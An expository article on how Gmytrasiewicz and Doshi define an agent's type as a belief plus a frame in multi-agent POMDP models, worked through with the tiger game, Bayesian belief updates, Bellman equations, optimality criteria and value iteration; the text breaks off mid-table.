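# Agent types as belief plus frame: how optimal actions are defined in multi-agent decision models

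## Acting on uncertain information: the concepts needed

In decision theory and game theory, an agent's *type* describes whatever is particular to that agent and affects its choices, such as what it believes and what it wants. The economist John Harsanyi introduced types into game theory in 1967–68 to analyse games whose players lack information about one another. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended the idea to a family of models from operations research and artificial intelligence. In these models, a type consists of the agent's belief and a *frame*, which contains the rest of the description, such as the agent's available actions and rewards. They start from a model of one agent acting alone in a world it cannot fully see, and also use a few ideas from game theory about agents who affect one another's results.

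### The POMDP

The simplest relevant model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action and collects a reward, and the world moves to a new state, partly by chance. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means here. The agent may be unsure where its action will lead, but it always sees its current state.

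A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that last assumption. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) illustrates the model with machine maintenance, where a controller sees only outputs that depend probabilistically on the machine's internal condition. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses the example of a robot navigating an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it moves or mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction, so it has to act on some memory of what it has done and seen.

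In their definition a POMDP has six parts, $\langle S, A, T, \Omega, O, R \rangle$:

- $S$, the set of states the world can be in.
- $A$, the set of actions the agent can take.
- $T$, the transition function. $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that the world ends up in state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\Omega$, the set of observations the agent can make.
- $O$, the observation function. $O(s', a, o)$ is the probability that the agent observes $o$ after taking action $a$ and landing in state $s'$.
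- $R$, the reward function. $R(s, a)$ is the immediate reward the agent can expect for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

The observation depends on the state the agent reaches, not the one it left. The list contains neither a starting belief nor a rule for adding up rewards over time. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026), a paper on planning methods, includes in its tuple an initial distribution over states and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi leave the starting belief and the reward rule out of the POMDP and put them in the type.

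### The tiger game

A standard small example comes from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. It receives a reward of 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger, and −1 for listening.

When the agent listens, the tiger stays where it is and the agent hears a growl from the left or the right. The growl comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with probability 0.15. When the agent opens a door, it receives the prize or is injured. The game then resets and continues, with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door. The growl the agent hears upon opening a door is uninformative because left and right are equally likely.

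The game therefore has two states, three actions and two observations. POMDPs in general have no separate category of information-gathering actions. Listening is an action like the others, with a reward of −1 and no effect on the world, and its value comes entirely from the observation function. An agent with no idea where the tiger is can expect $(10 - 100)/2 = -45$ from opening a door, which is far worse than the −1 for listening. Deciding when to stop listening is harder, and for that the agent needs to keep track of what it has heard.

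### Belief and how to update it

A *belief* is a probability distribution over the states. In the tiger game, the probability that the tiger is on the left is enough to specify the belief, because the probabilities for left and right sum to 1.

Suppose an agent with belief $b$ takes action $a$ and then observes $o$. Its new belief $b'$ gives each state $s'$ the probability

$$b'(s') = \beta \, O(s', a, o) \sum_{s \in S} T(s, a, s') \, b(s).$$

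The sum on the right uses the old belief to predict the probability of each state after the action, before the new observation is taken into account. The factor $O(s', a, o)$ then weights each candidate state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the constant $\beta$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The update is Bayes' rule, preceded by a prediction step that accounts for changes in the state.

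In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's paper, the action inside the formula's transition function mistakenly has the index $t$ instead of $t-1$. The agent chooses its action at time $t$ after making the observation of time $t$, so that action cannot have helped to produce the state behind the observation. Their observation function correctly uses the action from the previous step.

In the tiger problem, the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, listens, and hears a growl from the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. The weights are $0.85 \times 0.5 = 0.425$ for left and $0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.075$ for right, and rescaling gives $0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85$. If the agent listens again and hears a second growl from the left, the weights become $0.85 \times 0.85 = 0.7225$ and $0.15 \times 0.15 = 0.0225$, and the belief rises to $0.7225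 / 0.745$, or about 0.97. If the second growl had come from the right, both weights would be 0.1275 and the belief would return to 0.5.

The prediction step matters little in this example because the tiger stays put while the agent listens. It matters more in another example from Kaelbling and colleagues, in which four squares lie in a row and the third is the goal. The agent recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other three squares look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that would run into a wall stays put. The agent begins with a probability of one third on each ordinary square. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief over the four squares is 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief is 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent can infer from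 its moves and from not seeing the goal that it has probably been pushing against the eastern wall all along.

### Why the belief can replace the history

An agent can discard its history of actions and observations and keep only its current belief without making its later decisions any worse. Statisticians call a summary with this property a *sufficient statistic*. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cite Smallwood and Sondik for the proof.

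A plan for the future may tell the agent to do different things depending on what it observes. By the Markov property, the rewards that follow depend only on the present state and the plan, not on how the world reached that state. The expected reward of a plan is therefore an average over the possible present states, each weighted by its probability given the history, and these probabilities make up the agent's belief. If two histories lead to the same belief, every plan has the same expected reward after both, so the same plans are best. The agent also does not need the history to update its belief, because the update formula uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation.

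In the tiger game, ten rounds of listening can produce 1,024 different sequences of growls. Starting from 0.5, they lead to only eleven different beliefs, because the belief depends only on how many more growls came from one side than from the other. Kaelbling and colleagues computed the optimal policy for an agent that starts out ignorant and faces an endless game with discounting. The agent listens until one side is ahead by two growls, then opens the other door. When they lowered the accuracy of hearing from 0.85 to 0.65, the required lead rose to five, which raises the belief that the tiger is on the side with more growls to about 0.96.

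Cruder summaries lose information the agent needs. An agent that remembered only the most probable state could not tell a 0.85 belief that the tiger is on the left from a 0.97 belief, yet it should listen again at 0.85 and open the right-hand door at 0.97. An agent that remembered only the last growl would fail for the same reason.

The belief is sufficient when the agent computes it properly, which includes using the correct transition and observation functions. An agent that wrongly took its hearing to be 65% accurate would, after two growls from the left, believe with probability about 0.78 that the tiger is there, which would not be the true probability. Exact beliefs can also be impractical to use. The space of beliefs is continuous even with only two states, and the exact update becomes intractable with very many, so planners such as the one in *Belief Embedding Tree Search* work with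 approximate beliefs. As in 1973, an optimal policy still depends on the history only through the belief.

### Other agents: games, best responses and equilibria

A POMDP models a single agent, so it can represent other agents' actions only as noise in the transition function. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi try this with the tiger game by supposing that at each step something else opens each door with probability 0.1. Two growls from the left then raise the belief that the tiger is on the left to about 0.95 instead of 0.97, since the tiger may have moved between them. A more serious problem is that the noise is fixed, so the agent cannot learn anything about whoever is opening the doors, however long it plays.

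Game theory treats the others as agents who also choose. A *game*, in its simplest form, consists of a set of players, a set of available strategies for each player, and for each player a utility function, which gives a number to every combination of strategies. A *strategy*, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, is a predetermined programme of play, which tells the player what to do in response to whatever the others might do. If everyone moves once and at the same moment, a strategy is just an action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) the opening example is a game of this kind, in which Ann and Bob both gain if their choices match (Ann's utility comes first in each cell):

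| | Bob plays *l* | Bob plays *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays *u* | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays *d* | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 70% chance that Bob will play *l*. Then her expected utility is 0.7 from *u* and 0.3 from *d*, so *u* is her *best response* to that belief, meaning that no other strategy gives her a higher expected utility under it. If she thought the chance was 30%, her best response would be *d*.

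A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, as long as players may randomise. Matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, has no equilibrium in fixed choices. Its only equilibrium is for both players to pick heads or tails with equal probability. Ann and Bob's game has three equilibria: both playing for the top-left cell, both playing for the bottom-right, and each tossing a fair coin. The definition of equilibrium gives Ann no reason to prefer one of these to another.

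Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object to equilibrium as a guide to action partly on this ground. They also object that an equilibrium does not specify what an agent should do when it expects the others to deviate from it. They prefer that each agent predict the others as well as it can and then choose a best response to that prediction. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker held a similar view of rationality in games. He treated other people's acts as facts about an uncertain world, like chance events, and held that an agent has degrees of belief about them as it does about anything else.

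On that view, Ann is in much the same position as the agent in front of the two doors. Each has a belief about something it cannot see, and does best by choosing the action with the highest expected value under that belief. The best action depends on more than the situation. After the same two growls from the left, an agent with 85% hearing should open the right-hand door, while an agent with 65% hearing should go on listening. An agent with 85% hearing that began 99.99% sure the tiger was on the right would still be more than 99% sure after those two growls, and should open the left-hand door. To say which actions are optimal for an agent, an observer must therefore know at least how well it hears and what it believed at the start.

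## The two parts of a type: belief and frame

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi put everything the observer needs into one list. In their definition, an agent's type is

$$\theta = (b, A, \Omega, T, O, R, OC).$$

The first entry, $b$, is the agent's belief, the next five come from its POMDP, and the last, $OC$, is the *optimality criterion*, the rule for adding up rewards over time. The *frame* is the same list without the belief:

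$$\widehat{\theta} = (A, \Omega, T, O, R, OC).$$

A type is therefore a pair of a belief and a frame, $\theta = (b, \widehat{\theta})$. In the tiger game, the frame covers the three actions and their effects, the 85% hearing accuracy, the payoffs and the horizon, while the belief is the probability that the tiger is on the left. An agent is *Bayesian-rational* if it updates its belief by Bayes' rule and chooses an action with the highest expected value under that belief. For such an agent, the type alone determines the set of optimal actions, $OPT(\theta)$.

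### The frame, element by element

The tiger game is small enough that one can change the elements of the frame one at a time and see the effect of each. The arithmetic is simplest for an agent with one decision left. If it believes with probability $p$ that the tiger is on the left, its expected reward for opening the right-hand door is $10p - 100(1-p)$, which exceeds the −1 for listening when $p$ is above 0.9.

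The action set $A$ contains the actions available to the agent. An agent that starts out not knowing where the tiger is and cannot listen never finds out, so it expects −45 every time it opens a door. An agent that can listen but can open only the right-hand door does better, because it can collect the prize when the tiger is on the left. Once it is convinced that the tiger is on the right, however, it must either keep listening at −1 each time or open the door and accept −100 to reset the game.

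The observation set $\Omega$ contains the signals the agent can tell apart. If the agent heard growls but could not tell where they came from, $\Omega$ would have one member and the belief would stay at 0.5 however long the agent listened. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's two-agent version of the game, the agent hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence along with the growl, so $\Omega$ has six members instead of two. Changing $\Omega$ also changes $O$, which gives a probability to every observation in $\Omega$. Changing $A$ likewise changes $T$, $O$ and $R$, which have entries for every action.

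The transition function $T$ describes how actions affect the world. Suppose the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 each time the agent listens. Old growls then become less informative about where the tiger is now, and an endless run of growls from the left cannot raise the belief that the tiger is on the left above about 0.977. If the tiger never moved, the same run would bring that belief arbitrarily close to 1.

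The observation function $O$ describes how accurate the agent's senses are. If its hearing is 95% accurate, a growl from the left raises its belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.95, and an agent with one decision left should open the right-hand door. At 85% accuracy, the same growl raises the belief only to 0.85, and the agent should listen instead, while at 50% accuracy the growl doesn't change the belief.

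The reward function $R$ does not affect the belief in this game. Suppose the penalty for meeting the tiger is −20 instead of −100. After one growl from the left, the agent still believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there, but the threshold for opening the right door has fallen from 0.9 to about 0.63, so the agent opens it. With a penalty of −10, the agent would open a door without listening first, since opening one at random is worth 0 on average and listening gives a reward of −1.

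The optimality criterion also affects only the choice of action. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi list three common criteria. Under a finite horizon, the agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards over a fixed number of steps. Under an infinite horizon with discounting, it maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Under the averaging criterion, it maximises the average reward per step.

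Changing the horizon can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.92 that the tiger is on the left. With one decision left, opening the right-hand door is worth $9.2 - 8 = 1.2$, so the agent opens it. With two decisions left, opening the door now is worth only 0.2 in total, because the game resets and the agent's best next action is to listen, which has a payoff of −1. Listening first is worth about 5.4, because the agent can then open the door if it hears a second growl from the left and listen again otherwise. The agent should therefore listen first, although its belief, its hearing and the payoffs are the same as in the one-decision case.

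### Why the belief stands apart

When the agent hears a growl, its belief changes but its frame does not. Separating the two is useful in practice because solving a POMDP under a given criterion yields a rule that assigns actions to every possible belief, so one solution serves every type with that frame. As the agent hears more, it only has to look up the actions for its new belief.

The split also helps an observer who is unsure about another agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume in their two-agent tiger game that agent $i$ knows everything about agent $j$ except $j$'s belief. The possible types of $j$ then differ in a single number, the probability that $j$ assigns to the tiger being on the left. If $i$ also did not know how well $j$ hears, it would need a second number for $j$'s hearing accuracy, which would stay the same whatever $j$ heard.

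Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that an agent's frame stays fixed. In their proof of the belief update for several agents, one factor equals 1 if $j$'s frame is the same before and after a step and 0 otherwise. They justify this by assuming that no agent's action directly changes another agent's model. That assumption does not exclude a frame that changes by itself, as when an agent slowly loses its hearing. *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems*, by Chandrasekaran, Eck and colleagues, uses the term "type openness" for systems in which the kinds of agents can change at any time, but it sets such systems aside and studies agents that drop out and come back. Even in the tiger game, one part of the frame changes if the horizon is finite, because the number of steps left falls by one each time. Agent $i$ has to allow for this when it predicts $j$, who may listen with two steps left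 and open a door with one.

### Moving a parameter across the line

If an agent is wrong about how accurate its hearing is, the error is in its frame, and listening cannot correct it because Bayes' rule changes only the belief. The modeller can fix this by making the unknown accuracy part of the state, so that the agent has a belief about it that growls can change.

*Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) does this with the tiger game. The agent knows the transitions and rewards but not the accuracy of its hearing. Each state now consists of the tiger's position and four counts of past growls, one for each combination of the tiger's side and the side the agent heard the growl from. For each tiger position, the agent starts as if it had already heard eight growls, five of them from the correct side. It therefore expects an accuracy of 62.5%, while the true accuracy is 85%.

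Suppose the agent now hears a growl from the left. If the tiger is on the left, the count of correct growls on that side rises from 5 to 6. If the tiger is on the right, the count of wrong growls on that side rises from 3 to 4. The agent keeps both possibilities, with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. After a second growl from the left, the weights are $0.625 \times 6/9$ and $0.375 \times 4/9$, and the belief that the tiger is on the left is about 0.714. An agent that was certain of its 62.5% accuracy would have reached 0.735. Both agents expect the first growl to be correct with probability 0.625, but the first agent is less sure of the tiger's location after two growls because it is uncertain about its accuracy.

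Ross and colleagues simulated the doubtful agent 1,000 times, for 100 episodes each. Opening a door ended an episode and reset the tiger, but the agent kept what it had learned about its hearing. Its estimate of its hearing accuracy and its average return both improved over the episodes.

The state can be enlarged in more than one way. *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) treats the unknown parameter as a hidden part of the state that never changes, with a prior distribution over its values. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) pairs the state with the whole history, which contains all the evidence about the unknown dynamics. Unknown rewards can be handled the same way, as Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning*, and so can the unknown behaviour of other agents. In *A General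 Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents*, Hoang and Low (2013) give their agent a belief about the parameters behind another agent's behaviour, for instance those that govern how a human driver reacts in traffic. The agent can then learn about behaviour that an ordinary POMDP would treat as fixed noise in $T$.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that agents cannot manipulate one another's models, but one agent might dull another's hearing by making a noise. They allow for this by including whatever affects the senses, such as the noise level, in $S$.

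The enlarged problem is much harder to solve. For problems with a finite horizon, *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the new state space as exponentially larger than the original. If the counts can grow without limit, the new state space is infinite. Ross and colleagues proved in 2007 that an agent needs to keep track of only finitely many of these states at any time, but their upper bound on that number grows at every step by a factor of the size of the original state set.

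Some frame remains however much the modeller moves into the state. In the enlarged tiger game, the agent takes for granted that the transition function adds 1 to the appropriate count after each growl, and that its own accuracy does not vary between growls. If its accuracy does vary, the agent is again wrong in a way that it cannot discover, and the modeller would have to enlarge the state once more. The modeller therefore sets the boundary between belief and frame partly by deciding which doubts are worth the extra computation.

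### What the list leaves out

Moving a parameter changes $S$, the one part of a POMDP that does not appear in the type. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi include $S$ in the POMDP tuple earlier in the same paper, and *Multi-Agent Decentralized Belief Propagation on Graphs* (2020) reuses their two definitions without adding it. Formally nothing is missing, because the belief is a distribution over $S$, and $T$, $O$ and $R$ are functions that take states as inputs and come with their domains. Leaving $S$ out also suits a setting where all the agents share one physical world.

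Redefining the states causes a little more trouble. An agent that is certain how accurate its hearing is and one that estimates that accuracy from counts have the same actions, observations and payoffs, but their beliefs are distributions over different sets. The two types can't be compared entry by entry until the modeller specifies the states.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also deliberately limit a type to what they call implementation-independent factors. This leaves out details such as processor speed and memory, which may affect what a real agent does. They suggest that one could add such details to form a *complete* type, and in 2005 they described its definition and use as ongoing work.

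Including how an agent computes in its type would improve predictions of its actions. The type of the earlier agent, with a belief of 0.92 and two decisions left, implies that it will listen. But if its processor is so slow that it can compare only immediate rewards, it will open the door, and an observer who knows only its type will predict the wrong action. The experiment by Ross and colleagues provides a real example. They gave agents with the same prior and the same three-step lookahead different methods of storing an approximate belief. Two methods that carefully selected which possibilities to keep worked well with only two possibilities, while a method based on random sampling had to keep 64 to do better than an agent that never learned.

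Complete types bring what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call "additional complexity". An observer would have to find out about the other agent's hardware and planning method, and each possible speed or memory size would multiply the number of candidate types. Complete types also have a conceptual drawback, because they let the observer predict only what the agent's machinery will produce, which may be a mistake. $OPT(\theta)$ is instead the set of actions that are best for the agent given what it believes and wants.

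### The Recursive Modeling Method

This way of describing an agent came out of a decade of earlier work by Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee on the Recursive Modeling Method. They began in 1991 with the problem of coordinating robots in a nuclear reactor. One of the first papers, *The Utility of Communication in Coordinating Intelligent Agents* (Gmytrasiewicz, Durfee and Wehe, 1991), considers agents that communicate over an unreliable channel and must decide whether acknowledging a message is worthwhile.

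In 1995, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee gave a formal version in *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*. They represented an agent by a payoff matrix and a set of models of the other agents, each model with a probability. The payoff matrix gives the agent's payoff for every combination of the agents' actions. A model of another agent can itself contain a payoff matrix and models of other agents, which makes the representation recursive.

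In their example, two robotic vehicles are looking for good observation points. Point 1 offers information worth 2 and point 2 information worth 4. Both vehicles benefit from whatever either one gathers, but each bears its own travel costs. Trees stand between the second vehicle and point 2, and the first vehicle assigns a probability of 0.1 to the second being able to see through them. The second vehicle will go to point 2 if it can see it. Otherwise, going there is not an option, and its best choice is to stay put. The first vehicle therefore expects the second to stay put with probability 0.9. The first vehicle's expected payoffs are 1.4 for going to point 1, 2 for going to point 2 and 0.4 for staying put, so it goes to point 2. In later terminology, its two models of the second vehicle have different frames because they have different action sets.

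A payoff matrix combines an agent's belief with its frame, while a type keeps them separate. For a single agent in the tiger game, the matrix reduces to three numbers, the expected immediate payoffs of opening the left door, opening the right door and listening. These are −45, −45 and −1 at the start, −83.5, −6.5 and −1 after one growl from the left, and about −96.7, 6.7 and −1 after two. The payoffs for opening the doors change because the agent's belief changes, even though it hears as well as before and dislikes the tiger as much as before.

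*Rational coordination in multi-agent environments* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 2000) presented the method in journal form, and the 2005 framework extends it with belief updating and planning over several steps. *On Decision-Theoretic Approach to Game Theory* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2002) replaced the payoff matrix with a "recursive MDP", a POMDP whose states also include models of the other agents. Compiling the information in such a model into payoff matrices gives back the structures of the older method. The recursive MDP's tuple still lacked the agent's current belief and an optimality criterion, both of which are needed to determine what the agent will do. The 2005 type includes both. The word "type" comes from Harsanyi, whose types were vectors of attributes that held a player's private information.

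### Other uses of the word "type"

Later papers in the same tradition do not always keep to these terms. Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2015), in *Individual Planning in Agent Populations*, study how police should respond to a protest with more than a thousand participants. They treat "peaceful" and "disruptive" as two frames, and note in a footnote that a frame is close to what people ordinarily mean by a type. Eck, Shah and colleagues (2019) use "typed" in this ordinary sense in the title of *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*. They also write $\theta$ for a frame, which they describe as an agent's capabilities and preferences, so their $\theta$ differs from the $\theta$ of 2005. In their example, ground firefighters and helicopters put out fires at different rates and have different frames. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also speak of types of firefighting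 unit.

Belief plays no part in this usage for two good reasons. First, the frame is the only thing about an agent that changes how its action affects the fire. A helicopter crew that is wrong about where the fire is worst drops its water as effectively as any other helicopter crew, although it may drop it in the wrong place. Second, these firefighting papers use a simplified model of the other agents, which assumes that they see the physical state perfectly. Such agents have no uncertainty about the fire, so they differ only in their frames. Under the 2005 definitions, two ground crews with identical equipment and orders but different opinions about where the fire is worst have the same frame but different types.

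## How a type determines the optimal actions

An agent with one decision left has no later decisions to prepare for, so its best action is the one with the highest expected immediate reward. If its belief is $b$, the expected reward of action $a$ is

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_{s \in S} b(s)\, R(s,a).$$

In the tiger game, where $p$ is the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of $110p - 100$ and beats listening when $p$ is above 0.9. By symmetry, opening the left-hand door beats listening when $p$ is below 0.1. Between those values the agent should listen, even though it cannot act on what it hears, because listening has the smallest expected loss, 1. At $p = 0.95$, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 4.5 and is the only optimal action.

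### The Bellman equation for beliefs

With more decisions to come, an action also matters for what it does to the state and for what the agent learns from it. Since the belief summarises everything the agent knows, one can attach a value $U(b)$ to each belief, namely the highest expected sum of discounted rewards that an agent starting from $b$ can obtain. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi write it as

$$U(b) = \max_{a \in A} \Big\{ \rho(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o \in \Omega} \Pr(o \mid a, b)\, U(SE(b,a,o)) \Big\}.$$

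Here $SE(b,a,o)$ is the updated belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. The agent doesn't know in advance which observation it will make, so it averages over all of them, using the probabilities

$$\Pr(o \mid a,b) = \sum_{s' \in S} O(s',a,o) \sum_{s \in S} T(s,a,s')\, b(s).$$

This is the Bellman equation for beliefs, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value of a belief is the best available combination of immediate reward and discounted expected value of the next belief. The set of optimal actions contains every action that achieves this maximum:

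$$OPT(\theta) = \arg\max_{a \in A} \Big\{ \rho(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o \in \Omega} \Pr(o \mid a, b)\, U(SE(b,a,o)) \Big\}.$$

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi first write this set as $OPT(b)$, because they are discussing one agent with a fixed POMDP and criterion. They switch to $OPT(\theta)$ after collecting those parameters in the type. Every element of the type enters the formula. The maximum is taken over the actions in $A$, and $R$ and $b$ give the immediate reward. $\Omega$, $T$ and $O$ determine the possible next beliefs and their probabilities, and $OC$ gives $\gamma$.

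The expression in braces is the value of taking $a$ now and acting optimally from then on. Listening at $p = 0.95$ is worth little to an agent that will ignore the growl, but the expression gives its value for an agent that will respond to the growl optimally.

### The three optimality criteria

The equation above is for an infinite horizon with discounting, but the frame may contain any of three criteria:

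- Finite horizon of $n$ steps: maximise $E\big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t\big]$.
- Infinite horizon with discounting: maximise $E\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\big]$, where $0 < \gamma < 1$.
- Average reward: maximise $\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} E\big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t\big]$.

(Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi let the finite sum run from 0 to $T$, which makes $T+1$ rewards, but they describe it as a sum of $T$ rewards and their examples fit the count used here.)

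For a finite horizon, the value depends on how many steps are left. Setting $U^0 = 0$, one computes

$$U^n(b) = \max_{a \in A} \Big\{ \rho(b,a) + \sum_{o \in \Omega} \Pr(o \mid a, b)\, U^{n-1}(SE(b,a,o)) \Big\}.$$

Suppose the belief is again $p = 0.95$, but the agent now has two decisions left. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 4.5 and resets the game, so the agent then listens for −1, for a total of 3.5. If the agent listens first, it hears a growl from the left with probability $0.95 \times 0.85 + 0.05 \times 0.15 = 0.815$. Its belief then rises to 0.991, and opening the right-hand door is worth 8.99. With probability 0.185 the growl comes from the right, the belief falls to 0.770, and the best action is to listen again for −1. Listening first is therefore worth $-1 + 0.815 \times 8.99 - 0.185 = 6.14$. Adding a second decision changes $OPT$ from opening the right-hand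 door to listening, even though the belief is the same as in the one-step case.

The gap of 2.64 between 6.14 and 3.5 is the value of the information in the growl. Both orders include the penalty for listening once, so listening first helps only because the agent can leave the door closed after a growl from the right. At a belief of 0.770, opening the right-hand door would be worth −15.27, while leaving it closed is worth −1. Multiplying the difference of 14.27 by the 0.185 probability of that growl gives 2.64.

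Discounting reduces that advantage, because the agent collects the prize one step later. With two steps left and a discount factor $\gamma$, opening now is worth $4.5 - \gamma$ and listening first is worth $-1 + 7.14\gamma$, so listening first is better only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.68. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that discounting is equivalent to a game that ends with probability $1 - \gamma$ after each step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the game has an even chance of ending before the agent can use what it hears, so the agent opens the door. In such a game the expected number of remaining steps never changes, so a single rule from beliefs to actions can be optimal at every step. With a finite horizon, the agent generally needs a different rule for each number of steps left.

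Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi concentrate on discounting and remark that their approach adapts easily to the other criteria. The average criterion needs a careful definition of $OPT$. In the endless tiger game, an agent that listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than the other, and then opens the other door, takes 3.68 steps per door on average and earns about 1.08 per step. Waiting for a lead of three growls is safer but slower and earns about 0.98. If an agent first opens a door blindly, at an expected loss of 45, and then follows the lead-of-two rule, its long-run average is still 1.08, because the effect of a single loss on the average shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. If $OPT$ means the first actions of all plans with the highest average, it therefore contains all three actions at every belief, and knowing the agent's type does not help an observer predict its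 next action.

The usual remedy is to solve a related equation,

$$g + h(b) = \max_{a \in A} \Big\{ \rho(b,a) + \sum_{o \in \Omega} \Pr(o \mid a,b)\, h(SE(b,a,o)) \Big\},$$

where $g$ is the best average reward and $h(b)$ measures how much better it is to start from $b$ than from some reference belief. If the reference belief is 0.5, then $h(0.5) = 0$ and the right-hand side must equal 1.08 there. Opening a door gives −45, so it drops out, and only listening remains. Solutions to this equation do not always exist, and Kara and Yüksel, in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, review continuity and stability conditions that guarantee optimal policies.

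The averaging criterion can still be preferable in models covering years or decades because, as *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* observes, a discount factor treats the distant future as unimportant, including whatever happens after the decision makers' lifetimes.

### Value iteration

The Bellman equation defines $U$ in terms of itself, so it does not give $U$ directly. *Value iteration* starts from a guess, such as 0 for every belief, substitutes it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. If the first guess is 0 for every belief, the guess after $n$ rounds is the best discounted total over $n$ steps.

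Each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. Suppose two guesses $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $d$ at any belief. For a fixed action, the immediate reward is the same under both, and the future term is $\gamma$ times an average of values that differ by at most $d$, so the two totals differ by at most $\gamma d$. If corresponding entries in two lists differ by at most $\gamma d$, so do the lists' maxima, so the guesses still differ by at most $\gamma d$ after taking the best action. If $W$ is the true value function $U^*$, a round leaves it unchanged, and the distance from $V$ to $U^*$ falls to at most $\gamma d$. The same argument shows that there is only one solution, because two solutions at distance $d$ would have to satisfy $d \le \gamma d$, which forces $d = 0$ when $\gamma < 1$.

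The number of rounds needed for an error of at most $\epsilon$ is

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\log\big(R_{max} / (\epsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{\log(1/\gamma)} \right\rceil,$$

where $R_{max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty. For the tiger game with $R_{max} = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 88 rounds at a discount factor of 0.9 and 1,146 rounds at 0.99.

In practice, one can stop when successive guesses hardly differ. Hauskrecht (2000) reports in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that if they differ by at most $\epsilon$ at every belief, an agent that looks one step ahead using the latest guess loses at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ compared with an optimal agent. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.18. The optimal actions often settle much earlier than the values. When Kaelbling and colleagues ran value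 iteration on the discounted tiger game, the pattern of optimal actions reached its final form at round 56.

An action with a small loss may still not be in $OPT(\theta)$. If one action is better than the others at some belief, value iteration will eventually identify it, because the error will become smaller than the gap in value. No number of rounds can confirm an exact tie, though, because the two actions' values could still differ by less than the remaining error.

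### Why the value function is piecewise linear and convex

A more basic obstacle to value iteration is that each round has to update the value of every belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs. Smallwood and Sondik's 1973 paper showed that a finite description of these values is enough for any finite number of steps.

One complete conditional plan is "listen, then open the right-hand door if the growl comes from the left, and otherwise listen again". If the tiger is on the left, the plan's expected total is $-1 + 0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 1 = 7.35$. If the tiger is on the right, it is $-1 - 0.15 \times 100 - 0.85 \times 1 = -16.85$. An agent with belief $p$ therefore expects $7.35p - 16.85(1-p)$, which is a straight line in $p$. In general, a plan has one expected total for each state, and its value at a belief is the average of these totals weighted by the belief. The totals form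 the plan's *alpha vector*.

There are only finitely many plans of a given length, and the agent picks the best one for its belief. The value function is therefore the upper edge of a finite set of straight lines, or of flat surfaces if there are more than two states. Such an edge consists of straight pieces and is convex, meaning that it bends upwards. For the tiger game with two steps left, Kaelbling and colleagues found five pieces, which correspond to these plans:

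| Plan | Value if tiger is left | Value if tiger is right | Best when $p$ is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen, then open left whatever the growl | −101 | 9 | 0 and 0.02 |
| Listen, then open left after a growl from the right, otherwise listen | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 and 0.39 |
| Listen twice | −2 | −2 | 0.39 and 0.61 |
| Listen, then open right after a growl from the left, otherwise listen | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 and 0.98 |
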